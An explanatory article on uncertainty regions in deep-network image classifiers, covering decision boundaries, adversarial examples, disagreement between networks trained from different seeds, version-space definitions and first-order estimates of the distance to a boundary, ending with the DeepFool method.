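# Uncertainty regions in deep-network classifiers

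## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Deep neural networks do this well on average, but their labels are unreliable in some parts of the input space, called uncertainty regions. These are typically close to a decision boundary, the surface where the label switches from one class to another. In the strict sense used for deep networks, an uncertainty region is where copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random seeds, give different labels.

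Handwritten digits are the usual small example. MNIST, a standard dataset, has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey-scale pixels. Each pixel's brightness can be written as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so every possible image of this size is a point in the 784-dimensional cube [0,1]^784. Nearly all of these images look like television static, but a trained network still gives every one a label.

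### From pixels to a label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a typical network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. At the end of the chain come the logits, one raw score per class, so ten of them for digits. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits z_1 to z_10 into probabilities:

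p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose a picture of a 1 gets a logit of 5 for "1", 3 for "7" and 0 for the other eight digits. The softmax gives about 0.84 for "1", 0.11 for "7" and less than 0.01 for each of the rest. The hard label is the class with the highest probability, here "1". Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit is also the hard label.

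The formula does not guarantee that an output of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right. That depends on how well the classifier is calibrated.

### The response surface

The function from inputs to a trained network's output is called the response surface, a term from industrial statistics. Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, trace these methods to the British chemical company ICI in the late 1940s, where big experiments with every trial planned in advance had failed. Results often came back within days or hours, so it was better to run a few trials, fit a simple surface to them and run the next ones in the direction where the surface rose. Box and his colleague K. B. Wilson published the approach in 1951.

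Box and Liu's demonstration uses a paper helicopter, with flight time as the response and the dimensions of the wings and body among the inputs. They first fitted a flat surface with an average flight time of 2.23 seconds. Each step up in wing length added 0.28 seconds, while each step up in body length subtracted 0.13 and each step up in body width subtracted 0.08. They climbed that surface, refitting as they went, and reached flights of more than 4 seconds, almost twice the original time.

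A digit network also has a response surface, with pixels as the inputs. In one way it is easier to study than a helicopter. Statisticians write y = h(x_1, …, x_k) + ε, where ε is error, but a trained network has essentially no ε because the same image gives the same output, and another query takes very little compute. The shape of the surface is what makes it hard to study. Box and Liu ended with a second-degree equation in four variables, which has 15 coefficients. Such an equation in 784 variables has 308,505, and a deep network is much more complicated than that.

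*Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2021) writes the response surface as M(W) = c, meaning that network M gives image W the class c. This surface of hard labels is constant within each class region and changes abruptly at the boundaries, so the label alone doesn't show whether an image is close to a boundary. The response surface of logits or probabilities is sloped, and a shrinking gap between the top two scores gives at least some warning that a boundary is near.

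### The boundary and the distance to it

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, treat a classifier as dividing the input space into regions of constant label. The border between classes i and j is the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i is the score of class i. For digits, this is one equation in 784 unknowns, so the border is a 783-dimensional surface. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use the same equation with logits as the scores. Equal logits mean equal probabilities, so using probabilities as the scores would give the same border.

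The decision boundary consists of the points where the two highest scores are equal. A tie between lower scores does not affect the hard label. For example, the scores for "1" and "7" can be equal at a point where the score for "4" is higher.

Boundary distance is the length of the smallest change to an input that changes its hard label. For two classes with linear scores, it equals the gap f_i(x) − f_j(x) divided by the fastest rate at which the gap closes as the input moves. A logit gap of 2 puts the boundary 2 units away if the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, but only 0.2 units away if it closes at a rate of 10. The softmax probabilities at the starting point are the same in both cases, so an input can be classified with high confidence and still be very close to a boundary.

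"Length" needs a definition too. Carlini and Wagner list three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

Turning four pixels from black to white gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 2 and an L-infinity of 1. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. The first change leaves four bright specks and the second leaves a faint haze. The second is larger under L0 and L2, but the first is larger under L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three measures matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

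The ball of radius δ (delta) around an image is the set of all points within distance δ of it. Shu and colleagues measure this distance with L2. If δ is small enough, every point in the ball is a noisy but recognisable version of the original, and an ideal classifier would give them all the same label. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has less than one part in 10^400 of the cube's volume, yet it extends in 784 independent directions. A decision boundary that cuts into the ball along only one of them is enough to give some of its points a different label.

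Decision boundaries can lie close to test images in some directions. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest label-changing step from each test image, then for the shortest such step at right angles to the first, and so on. An ordinary MNIST network was 98.59% accurate on unaltered digits, but its accuracy fell to 1.77% with steps of L2 length 2 along the first direction. A network that had also trained on altered images of this kind, a method called adversarial training, kept 68.99%. Steps of the same length along the tenth direction did much less harm to the ordinary network, which was still 93.55% accurate. Even shorter steps were enough on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, where an ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 95.25% to 1.91% at a length of only 0.25.

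All such distances come from a search, which can miss a shorter route, so they are upper limits on the true distance to the boundary. For example, a training method called defensive distillation had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then succeeded on every image they tried, showing that the earlier searches had missed a nearby boundary.

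### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues first noticed them in image classification. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts from an image x, picks a wrong class t and looks for a nearby x′ whose hard label is t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. For an image that the network labels correctly, the length of the shortest successful untargeted change is again the boundary distance, so attack algorithms can also be used to measure that distance.

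Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacks also lower a loss, but they hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum of the squared L2 size of the change and a loss for the target class, varying the balance between the two terms to find the smallest change that worked. The fast gradient sign method is cruder and much quicker. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers the loss for the target class, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction.

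Shu and colleagues note that sampling at random from the full ball around a CIFAR-10 image does not produce adversarial examples. A directed search can find them with very small changes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner made a network mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which the human eye can't detect.

An adversarial example transfers when a second network, which the attacker did not use to build it, also mislabels it. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can therefore query the network, train a substitute on its answers, and try adversarial examples built for the substitute on the original. Carlini and Wagner treat transfer as common and well known. Shu and colleagues accept that it happens but deny that it is universal. In their experiments, images that fooled one network often got the correct label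 from others that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in random seed. This result is hard to reconcile with explanations of adversarial examples based purely on what the data and the architecture have in common.

### Why two seeds give two functions

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training it can set the initial weights, the order in which images arrive and any random alterations to them, such as small shifts. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, then takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

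new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The starting point matters because a deep network's loss has many valleys, and different starts end in different ones. The 60,000 training digits constrain the function at only 60,000 points and leave a great deal of freedom between them. Shu and colleagues trained ten copies of LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers, changing only the seed. The copies' error rates on the test digits ranged from 1.2% to 3.5%. Shu and colleagues describe this as similar performance, though the highest rate is nearly three times the lowest.

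Even a tiny difference in starting weights can change the trained network. Ly and Gong (2025) trained about 500,000 networks to study this in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*. In their main example, they trained pairs of networks from almost identical weights on digits with 50% noisy labels. The trained networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, and bringing the starting weights closer together did not lower that figure. Even when only the least significant bit of the initial weights was flipped, training ended at a different point in 47.7% of pairs.

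The two percentages measure different things, and the 2.9% is the relevant one for labels. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so many of the differences in where training ends may matter less than they appear to. The 2.9% also comes from unusually noisy data. Ly and Gong found similar behaviour without the noise, but outcomes became reproducible at smaller learning rates, usually with somewhat worse training performance. Their explanation is that starting points leading to one solution lie arbitrarily close to starting points leading to another. They make a strong case for this in a network with four weights. Their evidence for deep networks is weaker, though consistent with the explanation.

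When Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five seeds, the boundary distances for one image varied less between seeds than they did between images under a single seed. A digit close to the boundary in one network is therefore probably close to it in another. But two boundaries can be equally far from an image and still lie in different places, and the networks then give different labels to the points between them.

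### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the label that remains once the input is known. It arises where classes overlap in the data. For example, the writer of a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 might have meant either, and more training images would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the training set contains no 7 with a bar through its stem, the network may mislabel one that most Europeans could read easily, and more examples would fix the problem.

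The division is less clean than it sounds. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, point out that noisy labels also add to epistemic uncertainty, because a model must learn from whatever labels it happens to get. Ordinary linear regression shows how. Hold the training inputs fixed, assume equal noise everywhere and a model of the right form, and the variance of the prediction at a new point x is

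σ² × xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and X is the table of training inputs. The second factor is large when x lies in a direction that the training data barely cover. The two factors multiply, so noisy labels do most damage where examples are scarce. More data shrinks the second factor and with it the whole product, though it leaves σ² itself untouched. Nodet and George want to separate the two because the remedies differ: collect more examples in the thin areas, or get cleaner labels and more informative inputs.

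Disagreement between seeds does not distinguish these sources. On the scrawl, every copy may give "4" and "9" nearly equal probability, so a slight difference between copies is enough to flip the hard label. On the barred 7, the copies may differ because the training data did not determine how to label it. They may also agree and all be wrong, since they share the gaps in their training set. An accuracy of 99% on test digits is little help with any of this, because it is an average over inputs that resemble the training data. It does not identify which inputs get untrustworthy labels or show whether anyone can describe that set.

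## How an uncertainty region is defined

The phrase "uncertainty region" is older than deep learning. *Detecting uncertainty regions for characterizing classification problems* (Drago and Muselli, 2002) applies it to the inputs "whose classification is not certain". This definition doesn't specify what makes a classification certain. Researchers have used different criteria, and the resulting regions can differ greatly in size even on the same data.

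A one-dimensional example shows the differences. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold classifier labels a number "positive" if it is at or above some threshold and "negative" otherwise. The training examples are negative up to 0.4 and positive from 0.6, with none in between, so any threshold above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6 fits them perfectly.

### The margins of a support vector machine

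A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat surface, a hyperplane, that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. The hyperplane has the equation w·x + b = 0, where x is the input and training sets w and b. By convention, the nearest training points score +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The margins are the parallel surfaces through those points, and the uncertainty region is the space between them:

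{x : |w·x + b| < 1}

This strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. In the threshold example, w is 10 and b is −5, so the boundary is at 0.5 and the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a width of 0.2.

With more than two classes, a common approach is to train one SVM per class to separate that class from the others. Shu and colleagues describe the uncertainty region as the areas within the margins of all these SVMs. An input there may be close to several boundaries.

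Another way to define the region uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges show that when the two classes' hulls do not overlap, the SVM's hyperplane lies halfway between them. When the hulls overlap, they use smaller "soft" hulls inside the full ones. In *Support Vector Machines for uncertainty region detection* (2002), Drago and Muselli find the region by looking for the best supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches a hull and leaves all of it on one side. Their method can also find curved regions by using kernel functions, which let an SVM draw curved boundaries.

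Drago and Ridella (1999), in *Possibility and Necessity Pattern Classification using an Interval Arithmetic Perceptron*, give two origins for an uncertainty region: parts of the input space with no training examples, and parts where the two classes are about equally probable. Margins can miss the first kind, because an input unlike anything in the training set can be far from the hyperplane, get a score of 20 and fall well outside the strip. Counting every input outside both hulls as uncertain would catch it, but that rule is strict for images. A grey speck in a corner that is black in every training digit puts a picture outside all the hulls, even if the digit is clear.

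### Disagreement among classifiers that fit the data

A different approach compares many possible classifiers instead of measuring the score of one. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, call the set of inputs that a classifier labels positive a concept. The concept class C contains every concept that the chosen type of classifier can represent. A concept is consistent with the training set S if it gives every training example the right label. Their region of uncertainty is

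R(S) = {x : there are c₁ and c₂ in C, both consistent with S, with c₁(x) ≠ c₂(x)}

The set of all consistent concepts is the version space, a term from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In *Lecture 14*, Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018) call R the "region of disagreement", a more modern name. In the threshold example, the version space contains every threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6. These thresholds disagree on exactly the numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, so R is the same as the SVM strip.

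The size of R is the probability, written a, that a random input falls inside it. Here a is 0.2. If the true concept belongs to C and the training labels contain no errors, then a is also an upper limit on the error rate of every consistent concept. The true concept is then consistent with the data, so any other consistent concept can differ from it only inside R. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies at most 10% of inputs, while a threshold of 0.6 could misclassify nearly 20% if the true threshold is just above 0.4.

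Cohn and colleagues defined the region for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. A label from outside R adds no information, since all the consistent concepts already agree there. A label at 0.5 cuts the region in half, and labelling eight well-chosen examples shrinks it to less than 0.001. Only one in five random examples lands in the region at first, and that share falls as the region shrinks.

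The limit can be very loose, because R can be much larger than the error of any concept in the version space. Jamieson and colleagues measure the gap with the disagreement coefficient. For a given r, the coefficient's definition uses all the concepts that differ from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. The size of the region where any of these concepts disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest such ratio over all r. For thresholds it is 2, because a threshold can be off by r in either direction. For hyperplanes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, it can be as high as √d, which is 28 for d = 784. For intervals on a line it can be infinite. If almost every input is negative, a very short positive interval causes very little error but could be almost anywhere, so nearly the whole line is open to disagreement.

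R can differ from the SVM strip even when the boundaries are flat. With two training points in the plane, a negative one at (−1, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0), the strip between the margins is 2 units wide. But a straight line can separate the points at many angles, and for any input off the horizontal axis, one such line puts it with the positive point and another puts it with the negative one. R covers the whole plane except for two rays, one running left from the negative point and the other right from the positive point. When the classes are separable, R always contains the strip, because the hyperplane can slide between the margins without changing any training label, but R also extends beyond the strip if the hyperplane can tilt.

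### The choice of concept class

The uncertainty region R depends on the concept class as well as the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with classifiers that label points in the plane positive if they lie inside a rectangle. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the training data in their example determine the labels of two new points but not of a third. If the rectangle may also be rotated, the data determine none of the three labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that all the uncertainty in a version space is epistemic, because the setting assumes that every input has one true label and that the data contain no noise.

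A class that is too narrow can make R misleadingly small. Suppose the numbers from 0.1 to 0.35 were really positive, but no training example fell there. Every threshold that fits the data would give them the wrong label, an error of at least 25%, even though a is only 0.2. The guarantee fails because the true concept is not in the class. Noise can make R empty. If the same input appears twice with opposite labels, no concept fits the data, so the version space is empty and the formula, read literally, gives no uncertainty.

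Deep networks have the opposite problem, because R can be too large to be useful. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, cite a theorem that a large enough network can fit any labels on a given number of points. If a network can do this for one more point than the training set contains, then for any new input, some setting of the weights fits all the training data and labels the input positive, while another fits the same data and labels it negative. R is then the entire input space apart from the training points, and a is essentially 1, so the limit on the error is uninformative. Cohn and colleagues had already warned that with many hidden units R could cover the whole domain until the network had nearly learned the concept. R can stay this large even when the error is small, because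 the error could still be in many different places.

### One network's output band

A cheaper idea is to look at the output of a single network. In the early 1990s, researchers often trained two-class networks until the output was below 0.1 for every negative training example and above 0.9 for every positive one. Cohn and colleagues describe a "naive" method that treats everything between those limits as uncertain. This is the output band:

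{x : 0.1 < p(x) < 0.9}

where p(x) is the network's output for the positive class.

The band can be much narrower than R. Suppose that a network for the threshold example has learned the curve

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(x − 0.5)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with a slope parameter of 100. It reaches 0.9 where 100(x − 0.5) equals ln 9, or about 2.2. The band therefore runs from 0.478 to 0.522, a width of 2 ln 9 / 100 = 0.044, which is less than a quarter of R. At 0.45 the network gives "negative" a probability of 99.3%, but a threshold of 0.43 would fit the training data just as well and classify 0.45 as positive.

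The training data do not determine the slope. With the curve centred on 0.5, any slope above about 22 meets the 0.1 and 0.9 limits at the nearest training examples. At a slope of 22 the band would be 0.2 wide and match R, while at 1,000 it would be 0.0044 wide. Steeper curves have a lower loss on separable data, so longer training tends to narrow the band without any new information about where the boundary belongs. In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, an earlier account of the method, Atlas, Cohn and colleagues write that networks tend to become "overly confident" in unknown areas, and conclude that the band is generally a very small subset of the true region.

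An uncertainty region can miss a whole part of the concept, which is worse than being too narrow. Cohn and colleagues trained a network to recognise two separate triangles, with points inside either one labelled positive. In one run, the first random sample contained no positive points from the right triangle. The network classified that whole side as negative with high confidence, and its output band lay entirely on the left. After ten rounds of labelling points from inside the band, the network outlined the left triangle in more detail but still missed the right one.

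Regions defined by a single network are still used. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) marks an input as uncertain when its uncertainty score passes a chosen threshold. The score can come from any function that measures the network's uncertainty, such as the entropy of its softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, the 0.1 to 0.9 band is exactly the set of inputs whose entropy, computed with natural logarithms, exceeds 0.325. A different score can be more convenient, especially with many classes, but the region still depends on one network and one choice of threshold.

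### A most specific and a most general network

Cohn and colleagues trained two networks that fit the same data but lie at opposite ends of the version space. The most specific network, s, labels as few inputs positive as possible, and the most general, g, labels as many positive as possible. If s and g label an input differently, two concepts consistent with the data disagree about it, so the input belongs to the uncertainty region, R.

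To obtain s, Cohn and colleagues add many random "background" inputs to the training set and label them all negative, regardless of their true class. To give the real examples priority, each time the network trains on one, the procedure computes the remaining error on that example and then trains on one background input with a learning rate proportional to that error. The background inputs therefore have less effect as the network learns the real examples. They train the network g the same way, but with the background inputs labelled positive, and call the pair an SG-network.

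In the threshold example, s would end with a threshold of 0.6 and g with one just above 0.4, and together they would recover all of R. In general, a version space can have many most specific and most general concepts, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the training set. In that case, a single pair recovers only part of R. Training may also stop before s is most specific or g is most general.

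The pair still did better than random sampling in all three sets of experiments. One task was to predict whether an electrical grid was secure. With 2,500 random training examples, the networks had an error rate of 4.82%. When 2,000 of the 2,500 examples came from the region where s and g disagreed, the rate fell to 4.21%. On the triangles, the naive method was much more erratic than either alternative. These results are good evidence that the SG region contains useful examples, but they do not show how much of R it covers.

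### Disagreement among retrained copies

Shu and colleagues replace the version space with networks that someone has actually trained. Let 𝓜 be a set of copies of one network that differ only in their seeds. The uncertainty region is

U = {W : there are M_i and M_j in 𝓜 with M_i(W) ≠ M_j(W)}

Here W is an image and M_i(W) is the hard label that copy i gives it. The copies must have identical architectures, because even adding or removing a batch normalisation layer, which rescales the values passing through the network, was found to change the boundary.

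The formula for U looks almost the same as the one for R, but the two use very different sets of classifiers. R is defined over every consistent concept that the architecture can represent, including ones that training would never find, while U is defined only over the outcomes of training. Atlas and colleagues had already moved toward this definition by limiting their concept class to configurations "that the learning rule can produce".

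The copies may also get some training labels wrong. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) similarly relaxes the version space by counting a classifier as consistent if its loss on the training data is low. This makes the idea usable with noisy labels. It also means that U can contain training images, which R never does, and that neither region has to lie inside the other.

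If three copies in the threshold example have thresholds of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52, then U runs from 0.47 to 0.52 and is 0.05 wide. Each copy may have a very narrow output band and be highly confident almost everywhere in that interval, so comparing their labels reveals a disagreement that no single copy's output would show. The copies can also agree more closely than the data justify. The loss of a simple sigmoid classifier has no separate local minima, so with long enough training by gradient descent the threshold moves towards 0.5 whatever the seed. U then shrinks almost to nothing, although any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 would still fit the data.

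The 2021 paper defines U as the set of all images on which some pair of copies disagrees. The 2022 paper also requires that U "cannot be separated into disjoint regions", so it must be connected. Taken literally, this would mean that there is no uncertainty region if the copies disagree in two separate places. Shu and colleagues evidently mean each connected piece to count as a separate region, since they report several regions around a single image.

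Connectedness is hard to check in 784 dimensions, because two patches of disagreement may look separate along every line tested and still join through some other direction. Shu and colleagues tested boxes of altered images, which they built from attacks on one copy. These tests can show that copies disagree in a given place, but not where a region ends. The number of regions is therefore much less certain than the fact that copies disagree on particular images.

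### The number of copies and the size of the split

Adding a copy never shrinks the set of images on which some pair disagrees, because the existing pairs still disagree on the same images. It can reduce the number of connected pieces in that set, however, because a new patch of disagreement may join two old ones.

The growth can be large. Suppose that each seed in the threshold example produces a threshold drawn evenly from between 0.4 and 0.6. With k copies, the average distance between the lowest and the highest threshold is

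0.2 × (k − 1)/(k + 1)

This gives 0.067 for two copies, 0.133 for five, 0.164 for ten and 0.196 for a hundred. Shu and colleagues trained ten copies of one digit network but only five of each of their other networks, so the sizes of the regions would not be directly comparable. If 1% of seeds give an image an unusual label, five copies have about a 5% chance of disagreeing on it, ten have about 10% and a hundred have 63%. With enough seeds, U will include almost any image that can get an unusual label.

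Part of the problem is that an input counts the same whether one copy labels it differently or the copies split evenly. Cohn and colleagues noticed the same weakness in R, since only a few configurations may disagree with the rest near the edge of the region. They pointed to work by David MacKay that gives each configuration a probability, making it possible to measure how much they disagree. In the threshold example, if thresholds are spread evenly over the gap, only 5% of classifiers label 0.41 positive, while half label 0.50 positive. Both numbers are in the region, but the label for 0.50 is much more doubtful. A simple fix would be to report the share of copies that give the less common label, along with the number of copies. This share stabilizes as copies are added, instead of only rising.

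Hard labels also discard information. Two copies that give "positive" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 disagree on the label, while two that give 0.51 and 0.99 agree, even though their probabilities differ far more.

Not everyone accepts disagreement between plausible models as the right measure of ignorance. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) contrasts it with definitions based on the number of plausible models remaining or on distance from the training data. If the data have ruled out all but two models and those two give opposite answers, disagreement is at its maximum, but epistemic uncertainty measured by the number of models is close to zero. Disagreement is more useful than the number of models for deciding whether to trust a particular label, since one of the two models must be wrong.

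### What the training settings contribute

If U measured only what the data leave open, then the scale of the initial weights would not matter. It can matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out the effect exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples. The initial weights are random with standard deviation α, and gradient descent then fits the data perfectly. Across seeds, the prediction at an input x has the variance

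α² × ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training inputs do not cover. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so the initial noise stays in the prediction. In tests with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models at a time, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

The effect carries over to hard labels. Suppose the average score at x is 1, positive scores mean "positive", and ‖Px‖ is also 1. With α = 1, about 16% of copies give x a negative score, so ten copies would probably disagree about its label. With the same training data but α = 0.1, a negative score is ten standard deviations below the average, and in practice no copy would produce one.

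Young also shows that disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains. In this second setting, a hidden bit largely determines the label of the test input, but the training examples carry no information about the bit, so the best a network can do is answer 50%. As eight networks trained, a standard measure of the disagreement between their probabilities fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the uncertainty due to the hidden bit stayed at 0.368 nats.

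Hard labels might not behave the same way. Nearly equal probabilities can still lead to different labels, as with the scrawl between a 4 and a 9, and U would then include the input. Neither of Young's settings is a deep image classifier, and Young expects practical groups of networks to fall between them. Still, the results are a good reason to report the initial weight scale and the length of training with any estimate of U.

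### When every copy is wrong

The most serious gap in the definition is that copies can share a mistake. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) separates several sources of epistemic uncertainty. Procedural uncertainty comes from the random choices that the seed controls, and data uncertainty comes from which training set happened to be drawn. Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over many training runs and training sets. Distribution shift occurs when new inputs differ systematically from the training data.

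Retraining with different seeds tests only for procedural uncertainty. In the threshold example, a different sample might have included a negative case at 0.43, which would have moved every copy's threshold. Comparing copies trained on the original sample cannot detect this sensitivity to the data. Retraining on different samples would help, but it would not remove a bias that all the networks share.

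Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, on a made-up regression task. On one side of the input range, the data had almost no noise but the curve was hard to learn, and all the networks missed it in a similar way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there because the networks agreed. Its estimate of noise was too high because it included their shared error. The task is far simpler than image recognition, but the mechanism does not depend on that simplicity.

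U excludes an image when every copy gives it the same wrong label. If all the copies are wrong but their labels differ, the image is still in U. Shu and colleagues recognise the problem of shared errors and set apart transferable adversarial regions, in which all the copies mislabel a significant share of the altered images. These regions overlap with U, though. In one such region, one copy mislabelled 48% of the sampled images of a "1" and another mislabelled 97.4%. At least 49% of the images therefore received the correct label from the first copy and a wrong label from the second, so they are also in U.

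## Estimating the region from one network's response surface

Training ten copies of a network costs about ten times as much as training one, and someone who downloads a finished network may have neither the data nor the hardware to train another. A single network can still show where its own labels are fragile. The simplest region to look for is a strip around its decision boundary:

{x : d(x) < δ}

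where d(x) is the boundary distance of x and δ is a width that the user chooses. Estimating d(x) starts with the logits.

### The logit gap

The logit gap between classes i and j is

F_ij(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x)

where f_i is the logit of class i. The gap is positive where i scores higher and zero where the two classes tie. Its gradient, ∇F_ij, lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel, and the gradient's L2 length, ‖∇F_ij‖, is the fastest rate at which the gap can close. The distance formula for linear scores then gives an estimate for a deep network:

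|F_ij(x)| / ‖∇F_ij(x)‖

A gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 give a distance of 0.5. This estimate is first-order because it replaces the curved response surface with its tangent plane at x.

With ten classes there are nine rivals, and the class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest. Suppose "1" leads "7" by 2 with a gradient norm of 4, and leads "4" by 3 with a gradient norm of 10. Dividing each lead by its gradient norm gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the boundary with "4" is closer even though "4" has the lower logit. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore computes this ratio for every rival and keeps the smallest. It also adapts the ratio to other norms. For L-infinity, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If a gradient of norm 4 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each entry is 1/7 in absolute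 value and the sum is 112, so a change of 2/112 ≈ 0.018 per pixel should close a lead of 2.

The estimate needs the network's weights and one gradient per rival class, so it takes little enough computation to run on a whole training set. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses it because the exact distance is intractable for a deep network, and credits the approximation to Elsayed and colleagues.

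The estimate depends on whether the formula uses logits or softmax probabilities. Both give the same boundary, but the softmax flattens out as the logit gap grows, which inflates the estimate. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4 for that gap, the estimate is 0.5 from logits and 0.91 from probabilities. With a logit gap of 10 and the same gradient norm, the estimates are 2.5 and about 2,750.

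In *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, Yueksel (2026) proves a general version of this. Any increasing rescaling of the score that keeps zero at zero preserves every decision, but only multiplication by a constant also preserves every distance estimate. Yueksel studies recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant how much to change to be accepted. The simplest advice is a step of exactly the estimated length along the gradient. On three standard datasets about people, the share of such steps that led to acceptance ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the rescaling.

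### How curvature spoils the estimate

Let t be the distance travelled along the gradient direction towards the boundary. If the gap starts at 2, closes at a rate of 4 and has a constant curvature c along the path, then

F(t) = 2 − 4t + (c/2)t²

The first-order estimate ignores c and always gives 0.5. The path actually reaches the boundary at these distances:

| Curvature c | Distance to the boundary along the path |
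|---|---|
| −2 | 0.449 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.586 |
| 4 | 1.000 |
| above 4 | never |

The step falls short when c is positive, because the gap closes more and more slowly, and overshoots when c is negative. The gap and its gradient at the starting point are the same in all these cases, so they don't determine c. A second derivative at that point would give the curvature, as would one more query farther along the path. On a flat surface the gap at t = 0.5 would be 0, so if the network's gap there is 0.25, the curvature is 2 × 0.25 / 0.5² = 2, and solving the quadratic gives t = 0.586. Yueksel shows that when the step is short and the curvature changes slowly, querying at the estimated distance is, up to a constant factor, the best use of one additional query.

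The size of the error also has a limit. If the curvature in the neighbourhood is at most L in any direction and the gradient norm is at least γ, then under some further conditions the true boundary distance differs from the estimate d by no more than

L × d² / (2γ)

With L = 2, γ = 2.5 and d = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. This bound grows with the square of d, so the estimate is most reliable close to the boundary.

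Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the error of the first-order distance estimate on a real network. They trained a 12-layer network to separate ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to summarise each image instead of its pixels. For each image, they used numerical optimisation to find the closest point where the two classes tied. At distances below 0.01, the first-order estimate was about half the computed distance. At larger distances it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

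The gradient's direction was much more useful than the estimated step length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved along that direction until the label changed, the distance averaged only 1.06 times the computed minimum. For 7% of the images, however, they left the range of valid pictures before reaching a boundary.

The linear estimate may be more accurate in other networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used a smooth activation function, while many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports that the estimate was typically accurate in ReLU networks with ten inputs and improved as the networks grew. However, the inputs in that test lay between the boundaries of two classifiers, so many were probably close to a boundary, where the estimate should work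 best.

### Refining the estimate with an attack

Repeating the calculation gives a better estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool attack takes the first-order step, recalculates the gap and gradient at the new point, and steps again until the label changes. On the path with c = 2, the first step reaches 0.5. The gap there is 0.25 and the slope is 3, so the second step adds 0.083, and a third brings the total to 0.586. The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so the attack finally multiplies the total change by 1.02.

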